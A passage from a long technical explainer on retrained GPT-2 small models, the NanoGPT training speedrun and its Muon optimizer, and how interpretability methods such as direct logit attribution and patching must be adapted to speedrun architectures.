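In the fourth part, from late August 2026, Thomas turned to dropout during instruction training. Other researchers use it then because a small set of examples is easy to overfit. Thomas had instead kept whatever rate each model had in its main training run. He recorded in his draft notes that his settings for OpenAI's weights had no dropout. This can't fully explain why those weights scored higher, because his own highest-scoring model also had none and was more than five points behind.

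#### Loss as a guide to the score

Thomas had expected models with lower loss to get higher instruction scores. Across his 14 models after the bug fix, the rank correlation between lower loss and higher score is only 0.34. It rises to 0.69 without the two FineWeb-Edu models, so loss predicts the score reasonably well among models trained on the same text, but poorly across different texts. Even models trained on the same text can have similar losses and quite different scores. Two that Thomas trained on the same type of rented machine had losses of 3.674 and 3.692 but scored 19.45 and 14.64.

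### Why the average hides differences

Average loss doesn't show where a model makes its errors. Suppose two models assign these invented probabilities to the last five tokens of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to Mary".

| Correct next token | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| gave | 5% | 10% |
| a | 40% | 40% |
| drink | 1% | 4% |
| to | 50% | 50% |
| Mary | 64% | 8% |

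The loss on each token is *−ln p*, which averages 1.93 over the five tokens for both models. But model A almost certainly has some mechanism for working out who received the drink, and model B may not. If A gives "John" a probability of 2% at the end and B gives it 10%, the logit difference in favour of "Mary" is ln(64/2) = 3.5 for A and ln(8/10) = −0.2 for B, so only A would be suitable for studying the name-completion circuit.

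Such differences barely affect the average loss over a long text. B's loss on "Mary" is about 2.1 higher than A's, but if one token in a thousand is like this, B's average loss rises by only 0.002. That is less than a tenth of the change muteptr saw from switching to a longer validation text.

muteptr's LAMBADA results may be a real example of the same effect. The model's perplexity on the benchmark is 27.8, better than the original's roughly 35, but it ranks the right word first in 28.3% of passages, against about 33% for the original. The retrained model gives the right word more probability on average and still gets fewer answers right. The figures for the original are approximate, though, and may come from a slightly different procedure.

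Models with nearly equal losses can also have different architectures. muteptr trained another model on the same text for the same number of tokens, but with rotary position embeddings, a different kind of MLP and separate input and output matrices. Its loss was 2.955, against 2.965 for the model with GPT-2's architecture, and muteptr found no significant difference on any accuracy benchmark. A researcher interested in GPT-2's learned position embeddings could study them only in the model with GPT-2's architecture.

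### Which differences matter when choosing a model

A retrained model's ability to do the task being studied matters most. Before looking for the name-completion circuit, a researcher can run a few hundred name-completion sentences through the model and check the logit difference, which takes minutes on a laptop. If the model fails at the task, it has no circuit for it worth tracing, even if its loss is low.

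The gap on LAMBADA is a concern for interpretability research because many LAMBADA answers repeat a word from earlier in the passage, as in the name-completion task. A model that does much worse on LAMBADA may be worse at finding and copying the right word, or it may have learned less about novels. Testing the models on short sentences with made-up names would help separate these explanations, because completing them requires copying but no knowledge of fiction.

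The training text matters more for people who study what individual neurons or sparse-autoencoder features respond to. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu has probably seen less fiction, code and casual conversation than the original, so its features for them may be weaker or missing. Thomas's results are relevant to researchers studying how instruction training changes a model, since a retrained model may be a worse starting point than OpenAI's weights. For most other purposes, a few points on his test or a point or two on HellaSwag make little difference.

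A more direct check is to run the original and the retrained model on the same text and sort the tokens by the difference in loss. The tokens at the two ends of the list show which abilities only one of the models has. It helps to run the same comparison on two retrainings that differ only in their seeds. Their losses will also differ on some tokens, and a difference of that size between a retrained model and the original could be due to chance.

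## How did the speedrun cut training from 45 minutes to under 80 seconds?

Entrants in the NanoGPT speedrun cut the time mostly by training on less text. llm.c trained on 10 billion tokens, and by early 2025 the fastest speedrun script reached the same loss with 0.73 billion. Processing speed on eight H100 GPUs rose only slightly, from about 3.7 million tokens a second with llm.c to about 4.1 million with the 2025 script. The script needed fewer tokens mostly because of a new optimizer, Muon, and changes to the model that let it learn more from each token.

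### The task and the clock

Keller Jordan started the speedrun in mid-2024. The record goes to whoever trains a model to the target loss in the shortest time on a machine with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. In *Modded-NanoGPT*, the target is an average cross-entropy loss of at most 3.28 nats per token on the first 10,485,760 tokens of FineWeb's validation set.

llm.c's run, the source of the target, takes 45 minutes on H100s, and that time is the contest's first record. The original GPT-2 small would probably miss the target, since it scored 3.500 in Thomas's test on another slice of FineWeb. A model that reaches 3.28 therefore predicts FineWeb about as well as Karpathy's retraining did, which tells us little about how closely it resembles the original.

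The loss of a recent speedrun model isn't quite equivalent to llm.c's either. The organisers let entrants evaluate at any sequence length, as long as the model assigns valid probabilities to the text. llm.c's model sees at most 1,024 tokens at a time, but speedrun models have used longer sequences since November 2024. Text is usually easier to predict with more context, so some of the later entrants' progress may come from using longer context during evaluation.

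The reported times also exclude some setup. In the February 2025 version, the compiler took about five untimed minutes to prepare the code on its first run. Earlier entrants could also use a compiler setting that did about 25 minutes of untimed tuning to save about three seconds of training. The organisers banned that setting and replaced ten untimed training steps with a warmup on dummy data. Under the new timing, the same script's time rose from 2.933 to 2.997 minutes.

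### How the rules loosened

The rules were stricter at first. A November 2024 copy in BlinkDL's *Modded-NanoGPT-RWKV* limits models to 124 million active parameters per token, the size of GPT-2 small. A parameter is active if the model uses it to process a given token. A lookup table with one row per vocabulary entry therefore counts as a single row, so entrants could add a separate input table without exceeding the limit.

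By February 2025 the organisers had dropped the cap on model size from the written rules. The LessWrong post *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, which covers records into 2026, still describes a cap of 124 million parameters "with some minor variation". Entrants may have kept roughly to the old size by habit, or the rule may still exist outside the February list.

The speedrun has never relaxed its rule against changing the tokens. In January 2025 the entrant alexjc reached the target in 2.77 minutes with a different tokenizer, which nearly halved the vocabulary and so shrank the embedding and output matrices. That was faster than any official record at the time, but the organisers listed it only as a notable attempt because it changed the tokens.

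Almost everything else can be changed, including the type of network. BlinkDL replaced the transformer with RWKV-7, a recurrent design that carries a running summary of the text forward instead of comparing each token with earlier ones. With 123.7 million parameters, it reached a loss of 3.2715. The code was too inefficient to compete for the record, but the result shows that a network can meet the target without anything like GPT-2's attention heads.

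### Why one good run is not enough

Runs of the same script end at slightly different losses, so an entrant whose script averaged 3.281 could run it many times and submit one run that fell below 3.28. The November 2024 rules only suggested aiming for 3.278 to be safe. The organisers later required entrants to supply logs from enough runs to show, at a significance level of p < 0.01, that the average loss is 3.28 or less. A script whose true average was exactly 3.28 would pass less than once in a hundred attempts.

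This noise determines how many runs an entrant needs. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a variant of the contest with a stricter test, in which eight runs must average below 3.27859. The company puts the chance of passing by luck at roughly one in a thousand. If the losses follow a bell curve, these figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.0013 between runs. With the same spread, eight runs would pass the official 1% test if they averaged about 3.279 or less.

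### The record over two years

| Date | Time | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 min | llm.c's trainer on H100s |
| October 2024 | 24.9 min | Muon |
| November 2024 | 5.03 min | Attention over sequences of 64,000 tokens |
| January 2025 | 2.99 min | A mix of short and long attention windows, faster Muon code and other changes |
| Autumn 2025 | 2 min 20 s | About 16 changes, most of them worth one to four seconds |
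| March 2026 | 1.43 min | The 77th record |
| By June 2026 | 79.7 s | The record that Recursive's system beat |
| June 2026 | 77.34 s | Changes found by Recursive's automated system |

Progress came in bursts, and between 4 October and 24 November 2024 entrants set 11 records that cut the time from 31.4 minutes to 4.66. The 14 October record cut it from 22.3 minutes to 15.2 with squared ReLU, normalised queries and keys, and output layers that start at zero. Separating the input and output matrices later cut it from 12.0 minutes to 10.8, and new skip connections, along with smaller adjustments, then cut it to 8.2.

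An entrant cut the time from 7.2 minutes to 5.03 by training on sequences of 64,000 tokens instead of 1,024. The longer sequences were made possible by FlexAttention, a new PyTorch tool that lets a programmer specify which earlier tokens each position can attend to. A few days later another entrant cut the time to 4.66 minutes by starting with a short attention window and widening it during training.

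The record then stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025, and some observers thought the contest was finished. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes the autumn's gains, which came largely from its writer, who had been looking at language models for six months in spare time and had no job in AI.

A 77.34-second training run uses 0.17 GPU-hours. That costs about 60 cents at $3.44 an hour, the 2024 rental price for an H100 in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*. If compiling still takes five minutes, it costs about four times as much as the training.

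### How Muon works

Muon stands for "momentum orthogonalized by Newton-Schulz". Like AdamW, it keeps a running total of past gradients, but it computes the update for each weight matrix as a whole, while AdamW computes a separate update for each weight.

Write *G* for the gradient of one weight matrix *W*. At every step, Muon updates a momentum matrix *M* and combines it with the current gradient:

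*M ← β M + G*

*X = G + β M*

Here *β* is a constant a little below 1. Adding *G* again in the second line gives the newest gradient some extra weight. Muon next divides *X* by its length, measured as in gradient clipping, and then repeats the following step five times:

*X ← 3.4445 X − 4.7750 (XXᵀ) X + 2.0315 (XXᵀ)² X*

Finally, it updates the weights with *W ← W − η X*, where *η* is the learning rate. Some versions also rescale *X* or add weight decay.

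The repeated step is the Newton-Schulz iteration, and it changes the matrix's singular values. Any matrix stretches vectors by different amounts along a set of perpendicular directions, and the singular values are those amounts. Multiplying by *XXᵀ* leaves the directions alone and multiplies each singular value *s* by *s²*, so each round has this effect on every singular value:

*s ← 3.4445 s − 4.7750 s³ + 2.0315 s⁵*

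Suppose *X* is the two-by-two matrix with rows (1.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.1). It stretches the direction (1, 1) by a factor of 2 and the direction (1, −1) by a factor of 0.2. Using *X* directly as an update would change the weights ten times as much along the first direction as along the second. Dividing *X* by its length, about 2.01, gives singular values of 0.995 and 0.100. These values then change as follows.

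| Round | Along (1, 1) | Along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.995 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.705 | 0.338 |
| 2 | 1.109 | 0.989 |
| 3 | 0.715 | 0.710 |
| 4 | 1.097 | 1.103 |
| 5 | 0.702 | 0.709 |

The final matrix has rows of about (0.705, −0.003) and (−0.003, 0.705), so the update is almost equally strong in both directions. An exact calculation would set both singular values to 1 and give the identity matrix, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1).

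On the first training step, AdamW would instead divide each entry of the same gradient matrix by that entry's own size, so all four positive entries would become 1. The resulting matrix stretches (1, 1) by a factor of 2 and sends (1, −1) to zero, so the weaker direction disappears from the update. On later steps, AdamW's running averages make the effect less extreme.

Muon's developers noticed that a few directions nearly always dominate the updates of older optimizers. They speculate that the weaker directions matter for learning and that Muon helps by strengthening them.

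The coefficients are a compromise between speed and accuracy. The singular values in the table keep jumping between about 0.7 and 1.1 instead of settling at 1, and in general they end up between 0.68 and 1.13. The developers accepted this because it did not make training noticeably worse and because the large first coefficient amplifies small singular values quickly, by up to about 485 times in five rounds. Coefficients of 2, −1.5 and 0.5 would bring the values to exactly 1, but they only double a tiny singular value in each round, so they would need about nine rounds for the same amplification. Even with Muon's coefficients, a singular value that starts at 0.0001 reaches only about 0.05 after five rounds, so Muon equalises the directions only roughly.

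A standard algorithm can compute the singular values and directions exactly, but it would have been too slow. Newton-Schulz only needs matrix multiplications, which GPUs do quickly, and it works with low-precision numbers. *Modded-NanoGPT* reports that Muon adds less than 2% to running time and increases learning per token by a factor of about 1.5.

Entrants use Muon only for the weight matrices inside the layers. They train the embeddings, the output matrix and scalar parameters with a version of Adam, because Muon works less well on the first two and doesn't apply to scalars. In autumn 2025 they replaced Newton-Schulz with a more accurate method called Polar Express, which saved about one second.

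### Which changes saved the time

The record history can't show how much of the gain came from Muon alone, because entrants changed other things at the same time. For a cleaner comparison, flukeskywalker built two ordinary 12-layer transformers from the contest's code in *modded-nanoGPT-remixed*. Both have rotary position embeddings, squared ReLU and tuned settings, but none of the contest's more unusual techniques. The one trained with Adam reached the target in 10 minutes 15 seconds, and the one trained with Muon in 6 minutes 7 seconds.

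These two times divide the whole history into four stages whose factors multiply to about 35.

| Stage | Time at the end | Speedup | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| llm.c to the Adam baseline | 10 min 15 s | 4.4× | Standard modern architecture, masking between documents, tuned settings |
| Adam to Muon | 6 min 7 s | 1.7× | Mostly the optimizer |
| Muon baseline to the January 2025 record | about 3 min | 2.0× | Extra embeddings, shorter attention windows, a dropped attention layer, 8-bit arithmetic |
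| January 2025 to June 2026 | 77.34 s | 2.3× | Later changes of all kinds |

Updating and tuning GPT-2's design gave the largest single speedup. The factor of 1.7 for Muon is approximate, because the Adam model shares its input and output matrices, while the Muon model doesn't and also caps the size of its logits. flukeskywalker didn't have enough computing power to remove these differences by tuning.

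Crediting each record only with its immediate gain also understates Muon's contribution, because entrants later improved both Muon and the model around it. When Jordan and a colleague first introduced Muon, in October 2024, the record fell from 31.4 minutes to 24.9, a factor of only 1.26.

*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* also gives architecture the largest share. Its writer asked the language model Claude to assign each record to one category and checked a sample of the answers. Many records combine several changes, so the categories are rough.

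#### Hardware and software tuning

The same post distinguishes between doing less arithmetic and doing it faster on the hardware. Over the whole contest, faster arithmetic sped up training by a factor of only about 1.1, because llm.c was already highly optimised. Token counts are consistent with this, since the number of tokens processed per second rose by about the same factor between llm.c and the January 2025 record.

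However, two records that changed only the software or the number format together gave a larger speedup. Upgrading PyTorch cut the time from 13.1 minutes to 12.0, and storing activations in a 16-bit format cut it from 8.2 to 7.8, for a combined factor of 1.15. The estimate of 1.1 is therefore probably a net figure, because some changes that helped the model learn from fewer tokens also made each token slower to process.

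#### The order of the text

Entrants can't change the stream of tokens, but they can change how they split it into sequences. In the 2025 scripts, each GPU receives the first 2,048 tokens of at least 16 different documents at every step, so fewer sequences begin in the middle of a document, without the preceding text. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* estimates that this saved about three seconds.

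That post has similar rough estimates for all 16 changes. Changes to the architecture and attention windows saved about 10.5 seconds, software and number formats 9.5, the optimizer and batch sizes 5, and the order of the text 3. The total of 28 seconds is about 70% of the fall from three minutes to 2 minutes 20 seconds. Hardware tuning therefore mattered more in that period than over the contest as a whole, probably because entrants had already made the easier changes to the model.

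#### How original the ideas were

By March 2026, the speedrun had 77 records, and its 36 contributors had made training 31 times faster. A researcher at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, classified each record with the help of Claude Code by how obvious its idea was and where the idea came from.

Shallow and moderate ideas, such as upgrading a library or adjusting a setting, together made training about 21 times faster. Speedups multiply, so this leaves a factor of only about 1.5 for the deeper ideas, including Muon. Sorted by origin, techniques that entrants took directly from papers or libraries made training 6.7 times faster, techniques they adapted substantially 3.0 times, and new inventions 1.6 times. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, but a third of the later records were inventions.

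These figures also understate Muon's contribution, since nearly every later record relied on it. The public history omits failed attempts, so it doesn't show how hard these ideas were to find. Still, the classification suggests that most of a speedrun model's differences from GPT-2 are techniques that were already in use elsewhere. Some later ones, such as an attention mechanism that METR calls Paired Head Attention, have no clear precedent.

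#### Whether the gains are specific to the contest

The organisers scaled the October 2024 script up to 1.5 billion parameters, the size of the largest GPT-2, to test some critics' suspicion that entrants are only fitting their models to one score on one text. The model matched that GPT-2's HellaSwag score and cost $233 to train, against $576 for Karpathy's model of the same size. Two Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI, later used Muon to train their much larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

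But the organisers agree that some of the techniques probably won't work at larger scales, and single out those that impose extra structure on the network, such as the cap on logits. Lowering that cap from 30 to 15 was enough to set a record in January 2025.

### AI agents

AI agents have competed since late 2025, mostly by refining existing ideas. METR's list includes four records credited jointly to an AI system and a person. None is rated deep, though one system found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in which Codex and Claude Code worked on a separate track, where entrants can change little besides the optimizer and the score is the number of training steps. After about 10,000 runs and 100 human interventions, Claude had reached 2,930 steps, compared with the best human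 result of 2,990. The agents relied heavily on optimizers that people had published, and they could not improve on the baseline when the company required new ideas. In a later test without internet access, Prime Intellect started 18 models from a baseline of 3,290 steps. The best, Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726, while a person had claimed 2,600 in a submission still under review. On the main track, Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that proposes changes, runs the experiments and checks the results for cheating and chance. The company reports a time of 77.5 seconds, slightly slower than the 77.34 in the post on Backlist. Either figure beats the previous record by a little over two seconds.

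## Do tools built for GPT-2 small work on the retrained and speedrun models?

Software written for GPT-2 small works on a faithful retraining after a short script converts the weights. A speedrun model needs its own code because standard libraries don't support some of its parameters. Most analyses then need only small corrections. Lasting problems come from changes that let information bypass the residual stream, because many interpretability methods assume that all information passes through it.

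### Loading a faithful retraining

Most researchers use GPT-2 small through one of two libraries. Hugging Face's Transformers contains standard implementations of many published models, and TransformerLens adapts such models for interpretability. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer*, ordinary implementations make it easy to extract a model's weights but much harder to extract its activations. TransformerLens therefore attaches a hook to every notable activation. A hook is a point in the code where a researcher can record or replace a value, which is all that activation patching requires.

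The default settings in TransformerLens' `transformer_lens.loading_from_pretrained` module are GPT-2 small's dimensions, including the number of layers and the vocabulary size. A faithful retraining has the same dimensions, so all its weight matrices fit. Only the names, the layout and a few details differ.

Modular's *Weight adaptation* describes a script that moves GPT-2's weights to another framework. The script renames the entries and transposes some matrices. It also copies the embedding matrix into a second entry, because the new framework lists the output matrix separately. It skips two entries per layer that hold the mask that stops tokens from attending to later ones. One of these is named "attn.bias", which is confusing because training never changes it.

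A nanoGPT checkpoint needs similar treatment. Hugging Face's GPT-2 stores the attention and MLP matrices with rows and columns swapped relative to nanoGPT. If the script doesn't swap an MLP matrix, loading fails because the dimensions don't match. But each layer's attention output matrix is 768 × 768, so a missed swap there causes no error and the model produces nonsense. The script must also delete the 47 padding rows of the vocabulary. If the model was trained without biases, the script sets them to zero, which doesn't change the output.

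llm.c comes with a converter for Hugging Face's format, export_hf.py. ulmentflam, in *GPT-2 124M, trained from scratch on FineWeb (llm.mojo)*, used it for the model trained on a single GB10 chip. That model's training program writes llm.c's file format except for one identifying number at the start, so ulmentflam's script copies the file, corrects the number and runs the converter on the copy. The result loads as an ordinary GPT-2. The file takes up only 249 megabytes because it stores two bytes per weight, which rounds each weight by up to about 0.4%.

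TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures.nanogpt module* documents a nanoGPT adapter with its own weight-conversion method, so a checkpoint doesn't have to be converted to Hugging Face's format first. With either route, the best check is to run the same prompts before and after conversion and compare the logits, as submarat did.

christianrss and submarat have already converted retrained models to Hugging Face's format. *Chris-GPT-2 124M*, from christianrss, was trained on about 10 billion FineWeb-Edu tokens. A researcher can load one of these models next to OpenAI's weights, give both the same tokens and record their activations under the same names. However, there is no reason for the same direction in the two models' residual streams to represent the same thing. A sparse autoencoder trained on the original will run on a retrained model's activations, since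 they have the right size, but its features will be meaningless there.

### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution splits a logit into the contributions of individual heads and MLPs. It is among the tools in the field that take the least compute, because it needs only one run of the model. It is also a clear example of how the speedrun's changes affect an analysis.

Let *r* be the residual vector at the last token position after all 12 layers. Every part of GPT-2 only adds to this vector, so

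*r = e + p + (144 head outputs) + (12 MLP outputs) + b*,

where *e* is the token embedding, *p* the position embedding and *b* the sum of the attention layers' constant biases. The final LayerNorm turns *r* into

*γ ⊙ (r − mean(r)) / σ + β*.

Here *σ* is the spread of the 768 numbers in *r*, *γ* and *β* are the learned scale and shift, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The logit of a token is the dot product of this result with the token's row *u* in the embedding matrix.

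For the sentence about Mary and John, the quantity of interest is the difference between two logits. Write *w = γ ⊙ (u_Mary − u_John)*. Subtracting the mean from a sum is the same as subtracting each term's own mean, so the difference becomes

*D = Σ w · (c − mean(c)) / σ + constant*,

where the sum runs over all the components *c* in the first equation. Each term is the contribution of one head, MLP or embedding. A researcher measures *σ* once, on the actual run, and uses that number for every term. The contributions then add up exactly to the logit difference.

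A head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors from individual tokens, so its contribution can also be split by source token. For example, the analysis can show that a head raised the logit of "Mary" by attending to the earlier "Mary".

A component's contribution can differ from the effect of removing it, because *σ* depends on the whole vector. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one head adds 40 to the sum before division, another subtracts 10 and everything else adds 20, with *σ* = 10. The contributions are 4, −1 and 2, and the logit difference is 5. Removing the first head leaves a sum of 10, so the logit difference falls by 4, to 1, if *σ* stays the same. If *σ* falls to 8, the logit difference falls by 3.75, to 1.25. One researcher avoided this problem by training GPT-2 further, in code based on nanoGPT, until it could work without LayerNorm.

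Direct attribution also understates the importance of components that act through others. A head that attends to the previous token may matter a great deal to a later head but contribute almost nothing directly to the final logits. Researchers use patching to find such components.

### Which speedrun model?

The speedrun's architecture has changed dozens of times, so a result about "the speedrun model" means little without the date of the script. *Modded-NanoGPT Walkthrough II* (2025) explains a version from about June 2025 line by line. The record list in *Modded-NanoGPT* shows when the speedrun adopted its main changes from GPT-2.

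| Change | Record date | Form in the June 2025 script |
|---|---|---|
| Rotary positions | 6 June 2024 | Half of each head's dimensions rotate |
| Squared ReLU, query-key normalisation | 14 October 2024 | Both in every layer that has the relevant part |
| Separate output matrix | 3 November 2024 | Starts at zero |
| Logit softcap | 6 November 2024, at 30 | 15, since 4 January 2025 |
| U-net skip connections | 10 November 2024 | Six, with learned weights |
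| Sliding attention windows | From November 2024 | A long window in some layers and half that length in the others |
| Value embeddings | 4 December 2024 | Three tables, used in six layers |
| One attention layer fewer | 17 December 2024 | No attention in layer 7 |

This model has about 276 million parameters, more than twice as many as GPT-2 small. The input embedding, the three value embeddings and the output matrix each have one row per vocabulary entry and 768 columns, or 38.6 million parameters. The speedrun still classes the model as 124M because only active parameters count toward that figure.

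### From the residual stream to the logits

#### A separate output matrix

GPT-2 uses the same vector to represent "Mary" at the input and to raise the logit of "Mary" at the output, while a speedrun model uses two different vectors. Code that uses the embedding matrix for both purposes therefore gives wrong attributions on a speedrun model, and copying one matrix into the other during conversion, as Modular's script does, would break the model. The fix is to use the right matrix for each purpose. TransformerLens already stores the two separately, and Hugging Face's GPT-2 has a setting to keep them separate.

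#### RMSNorm without parameters

The script replaces LayerNorm with RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root mean square without subtracting the mean. It has no learned scale or shift, so *γ* and *β* disappear from the equations above, which makes attribution slightly simpler.

Setting the LayerNorm scale to 1 and shift to 0 in existing GPT-2 code doesn't turn it into RMSNorm, because LayerNorm would still subtract the mean. By default, TransformerLens also subtracts the mean over the 768 coordinates from everything GPT-2 adds to the residual stream. This doesn't change GPT-2's predictions, because every LayerNorm removes that mean anyway, but it would change the predictions of a model with RMSNorm.

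#### The logit softcap

Just before computing probabilities, the script squeezes the logits into a fixed range using *30 × sigmoid(z / 7.5)*, where *z* is the raw logit divided by √768 (about 27.7). This equals *15 × tanh(z / 15) + 15*. The added 15 doesn't affect the probabilities because it is the same for every token.

Suppose two tokens have *z* values of 20 and 10. The cap turns them into 13.05 and 8.74, so the gap shrinks from 10 to 4.31. This reduces the ratio of the first token's probability to the second's from about 22,000 to about 74.

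Because of the cap, the effects of removing parts of the model one at a time don't add up to the effect of removing them together. Suppose one head contributes 6 of the gap of 10 and everything else contributes 4, all by raising the first token's *z*. Removing only the head lowers that *z* to 14 and its capped value to 10.98, a drop of 2.07. Removing only the rest lowers *z* to 16 and the capped value to 11.82, a drop of 1.23. These drops total 3.30, but removing both parts lowers the capped value by 4.31.

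The easy fix is to attribute the logits before the cap, which are still a plain sum once the RMSNorm scale is fixed. The capped logits are still the right ones for comparing two models' behaviour, because the models compute their probabilities from them. Comparing Wang and colleagues' average logit difference of 3.56 for the original GPT-2 small with an uncapped difference from a speedrun model could make the speedrun model look far better at the task than it is.

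### Inside the attention layers

#### Fewer, wider heads

The script's model has 6 heads of 128 dimensions in every layer except layer 7, which has no attention, for a total of 66 heads. GPT-2 small has 12 heads of 64 dimensions in every layer, for a total of 144. Code that loops over heads needs only the new head counts and sizes. Matching heads between the models is harder, because one wide head could do what two narrower heads do in GPT-2.

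#### Rotary positions

Rotary embeddings add no position vector to the residual stream. They turn the queries and keys inside each attention layer instead, one pair of dimensions at a time, and each pair contributes

*|q| |k| cos(φ + θ (i − j))*

to the score between a query at position *i* and a key at position *j*. Here *φ* is the angle between the two before rotation, and *θ* is the pair's speed. The positions enter only through their difference. A head can therefore learn to prefer, say, the token three places back, wherever in the text it happens to be.

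In the June 2025 script, 32 of the 64 pairs in each head rotate, at speeds from 1 radian per token down to 1/1024. The other 32 don't rotate, so their contribution to the attention score depends on the tokens' content but not on the distance between them.

With rotary embeddings, the position term *p* drops out of the attribution sum, and TransformerLens' function for retrieving position embeddings fails because it works only for absolute positions. Studies of how GPT-2 small uses its learned position vectors have no direct equivalent. But ordinary attention patterns look the same as before, so previous-token heads are just as easy to find. Rotary embeddings are also common in newer models, and TransformerLens supports several of those.

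#### Normalised queries and keys

The script applies RMSNorm to every query and key before comparing them. Each then has length √128, and the dot product of two such vectors is 128 times the cosine of the angle between them. The program multiplies this by 0.12, so no score can exceed about 15.4. (The walkthrough's formula divides by 0.12, but PyTorch's attention function multiplies by this number.)

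In GPT-2, once the LayerNorm scale is fixed, an attention score is a sum of terms, one for each pair of components that contributed to the query and the key. Researchers use this to work out which earlier head caused a later head to attend to a certain token. Normalising the query and key divides every term by their full lengths. The score can still be split into terms if those lengths are held at their measured values, which is the same fix as for the final LayerNorm and has the same caveat. Analyses that only multiply weight matrices together, without running the model, are affected more, because the sizes of the query and key matrices no longer determine how strongly a head attends.

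#### Sliding windows

Each attention layer attends only to recent tokens, within either a long window or a short one half its length. The script assigns the long window to layers 0, 4, 7 and 11, but layer 7 has no attention, so only the other three can use it. Tokens also can't attend across document boundaries.

The attention windows make no difference on the name-completion task, whose sentences have fewer than 20 tokens. They matter for behaviour that depends on distant text, such as repeating a phrase from thousands of tokens earlier. Only a few layers could contain the heads responsible for this, so the absence of such heads in the other layers is a result of the mask and shows little about training.

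### Squared ReLU neurons

GELU, the activation function in GPT-2's MLPs, is nearly linear for large positive inputs, whereas the speedrun model's squared ReLU grows quadratically. Running the speedrun model through code that applies GELU gives wrong activations, but that takes one line to fix. Even with the right function, the different shape affects how well an analysis can divide a neuron's output among its causes.

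Suppose two earlier heads each add 1 to a neuron's input. Squared ReLU gives 4 for an input of 2 and 1 for an input of 1, so removing either head lowers the output by 3 and removing both lowers it by 4. GELU gives 1.95 and 0.84, so removing either head lowers the output by 1.11 and removing both lowers it by 1.95. Under both functions, the separate effects add up to more than the joint effect, but the gap is much smaller with GELU. Methods that approximate the neuron as linear, such as multiplying a gradient by a change in activation, should therefore be less accurate on speedrun models, which use squared ReLU. Patching avoids this approximation by recomputing the output exactly.

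Squared ReLU conveniently makes a neuron's output exactly zero whenever its input is negative. Because the script's MLPs have no biases, the sign of the weighted sum alone determines whether the neuron is active.

### Routes around the residual stream

In GPT-2 small, the residual vectors after each layer contain everything that later layers receive. If a researcher replaces the vectors at every position after layer 8 with those from another text, the last three layers behave as though the model had read that text. Layer-by-layer patching depends on this, and so does the idea that a sparse autoencoder trained on the residual stream at one layer describes the model's whole state there. Several of the speedrun's changes give later layers information that the residual vectors don't contain.

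#### Value embeddings

Each of the three value-embedding tables has a row of 768 numbers per vocabulary entry. The script splits the row among the six heads of a layer and mixes it into their value vectors:

*v = λ₀ v_stream + λ₁ v_table*.

Both mixing weights start at 0.5 and change during training. Layers 0 to 2 each use a different table, and layers 9 to 11 reuse those three tables.

Suppose a head in layer 10 copies "Mary" from earlier in the sentence. In GPT-2, the residual stream has to carry the token's identity through ten layers to reach that head. In the speedrun model, the value-embedding table supplies it directly. A researcher who replaces the residual vector at the "Mary" position with one from a sentence about Anna may therefore still see the model answer "Mary" and wrongly conclude that the name was not stored at that position.

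The repair is fairly simple because the formula is a sum. A head's contribution to the logits splits into a part from the stream and a part from the table, so a patching experiment can substitute Anna's row in the table along with the stream. The table's part is easier to interpret than most of GPT-2 because it depends only on the token and the attention weights. For each word in the vocabulary, a researcher can calculate in advance what the table's part would add to the logits if a head copied that word.

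#### U-net skip connections

The script stores the residual vector after each of layers 0 to 5 and adds these vectors back in reverse order, so layer 6 receives the output of layer 5, layer 7 that of layer 4, and so on to layer 11, which receives that of layer 0. Each added vector has a learned weight that starts at 1. Layer 6 already takes its input from layer 5, so the first connection only makes the existing vector larger. Every layer also mixes in some of the initial token embedding, with a weight that starts at 0.

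The final vector is still a sum of component outputs, but some of them count several times. At the starting weights, the embedding and everything layer 0 adds appear seven times, layer 1's output appears six times, and so on down to layer 5's, which appears twice. The outputs of layers 6 to 11 appear once each. Training changes these factors, and a researcher can calculate the new ones from the saved weights. Direct logit attribution works after multiplying each component by its factor. Standard code that omits the factors would severely understate early layers, and its contributions would not add up to the logits.

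Patching is harder to repair, though it is possible with enough hooks. Someone who replaces the residual vectors after layer 8 also has to replace the initial embedding, the value embeddings, and the stored outputs of layers 2, 1 and 0, which enter again at layers 9, 10 and 11. No single vector contains the model's full state at that depth, so an autoencoder trained on the residual stream after layer 8 would miss the information carried by these other routes. Researchers often use a head's layer as a clue to its role in GPT-2, but that clue is less reliable here because a head in layer 0 has a direct connection to layer 11.

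#### Later additions

Scripts from autumn 2025 have further changes of this kind. The skip connections start at a weight of 0.18 instead of 1. Just before the output, the model subtracts about half of what the first two-thirds of its layers contributed, so a calculation with the June factors would be wrong for these layers. The model also multiplies each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 computed from the first 12 entries of the residual vector, so an attention pattern alone no longer shows whether a head is doing anything. In many models, an idle head attends to the first token of the text. The gates make this much less common, so researchers have to find idle heads by reading the gates instead.

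### Running a speedrun model

The June 2025 script returns only the loss, so a researcher first has to change it to return logits. It also accepts only one sequence at a time, and the length must be a multiple of 128 tokens, which is much longer than a name-completion sentence. Because the script masks attention between documents, a researcher can put many sentences into one long sequence, each starting with the end-of-document marker, without any sentence affecting another. A sentence's place in the sequence doesn't matter either, because rotary positions depend only on the distances between tokens.

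The speedrun model can't be converted to Hugging Face's format with existing classes. According to a reply about a nanoGPT-based model in the forum thread *pt PyTorch Model ->PreTrainedModel*, the Transformers library must already contain the architecture, and every parameter must have a counterpart. A faithful retraining meets both conditions, but GPT-2's class has no counterpart for the speedrun's value embeddings, skip weights and mixing weights, so someone would have to write a new class. Adding PyTorch hooks to the training script's own model and running it without compilation is probably easier.

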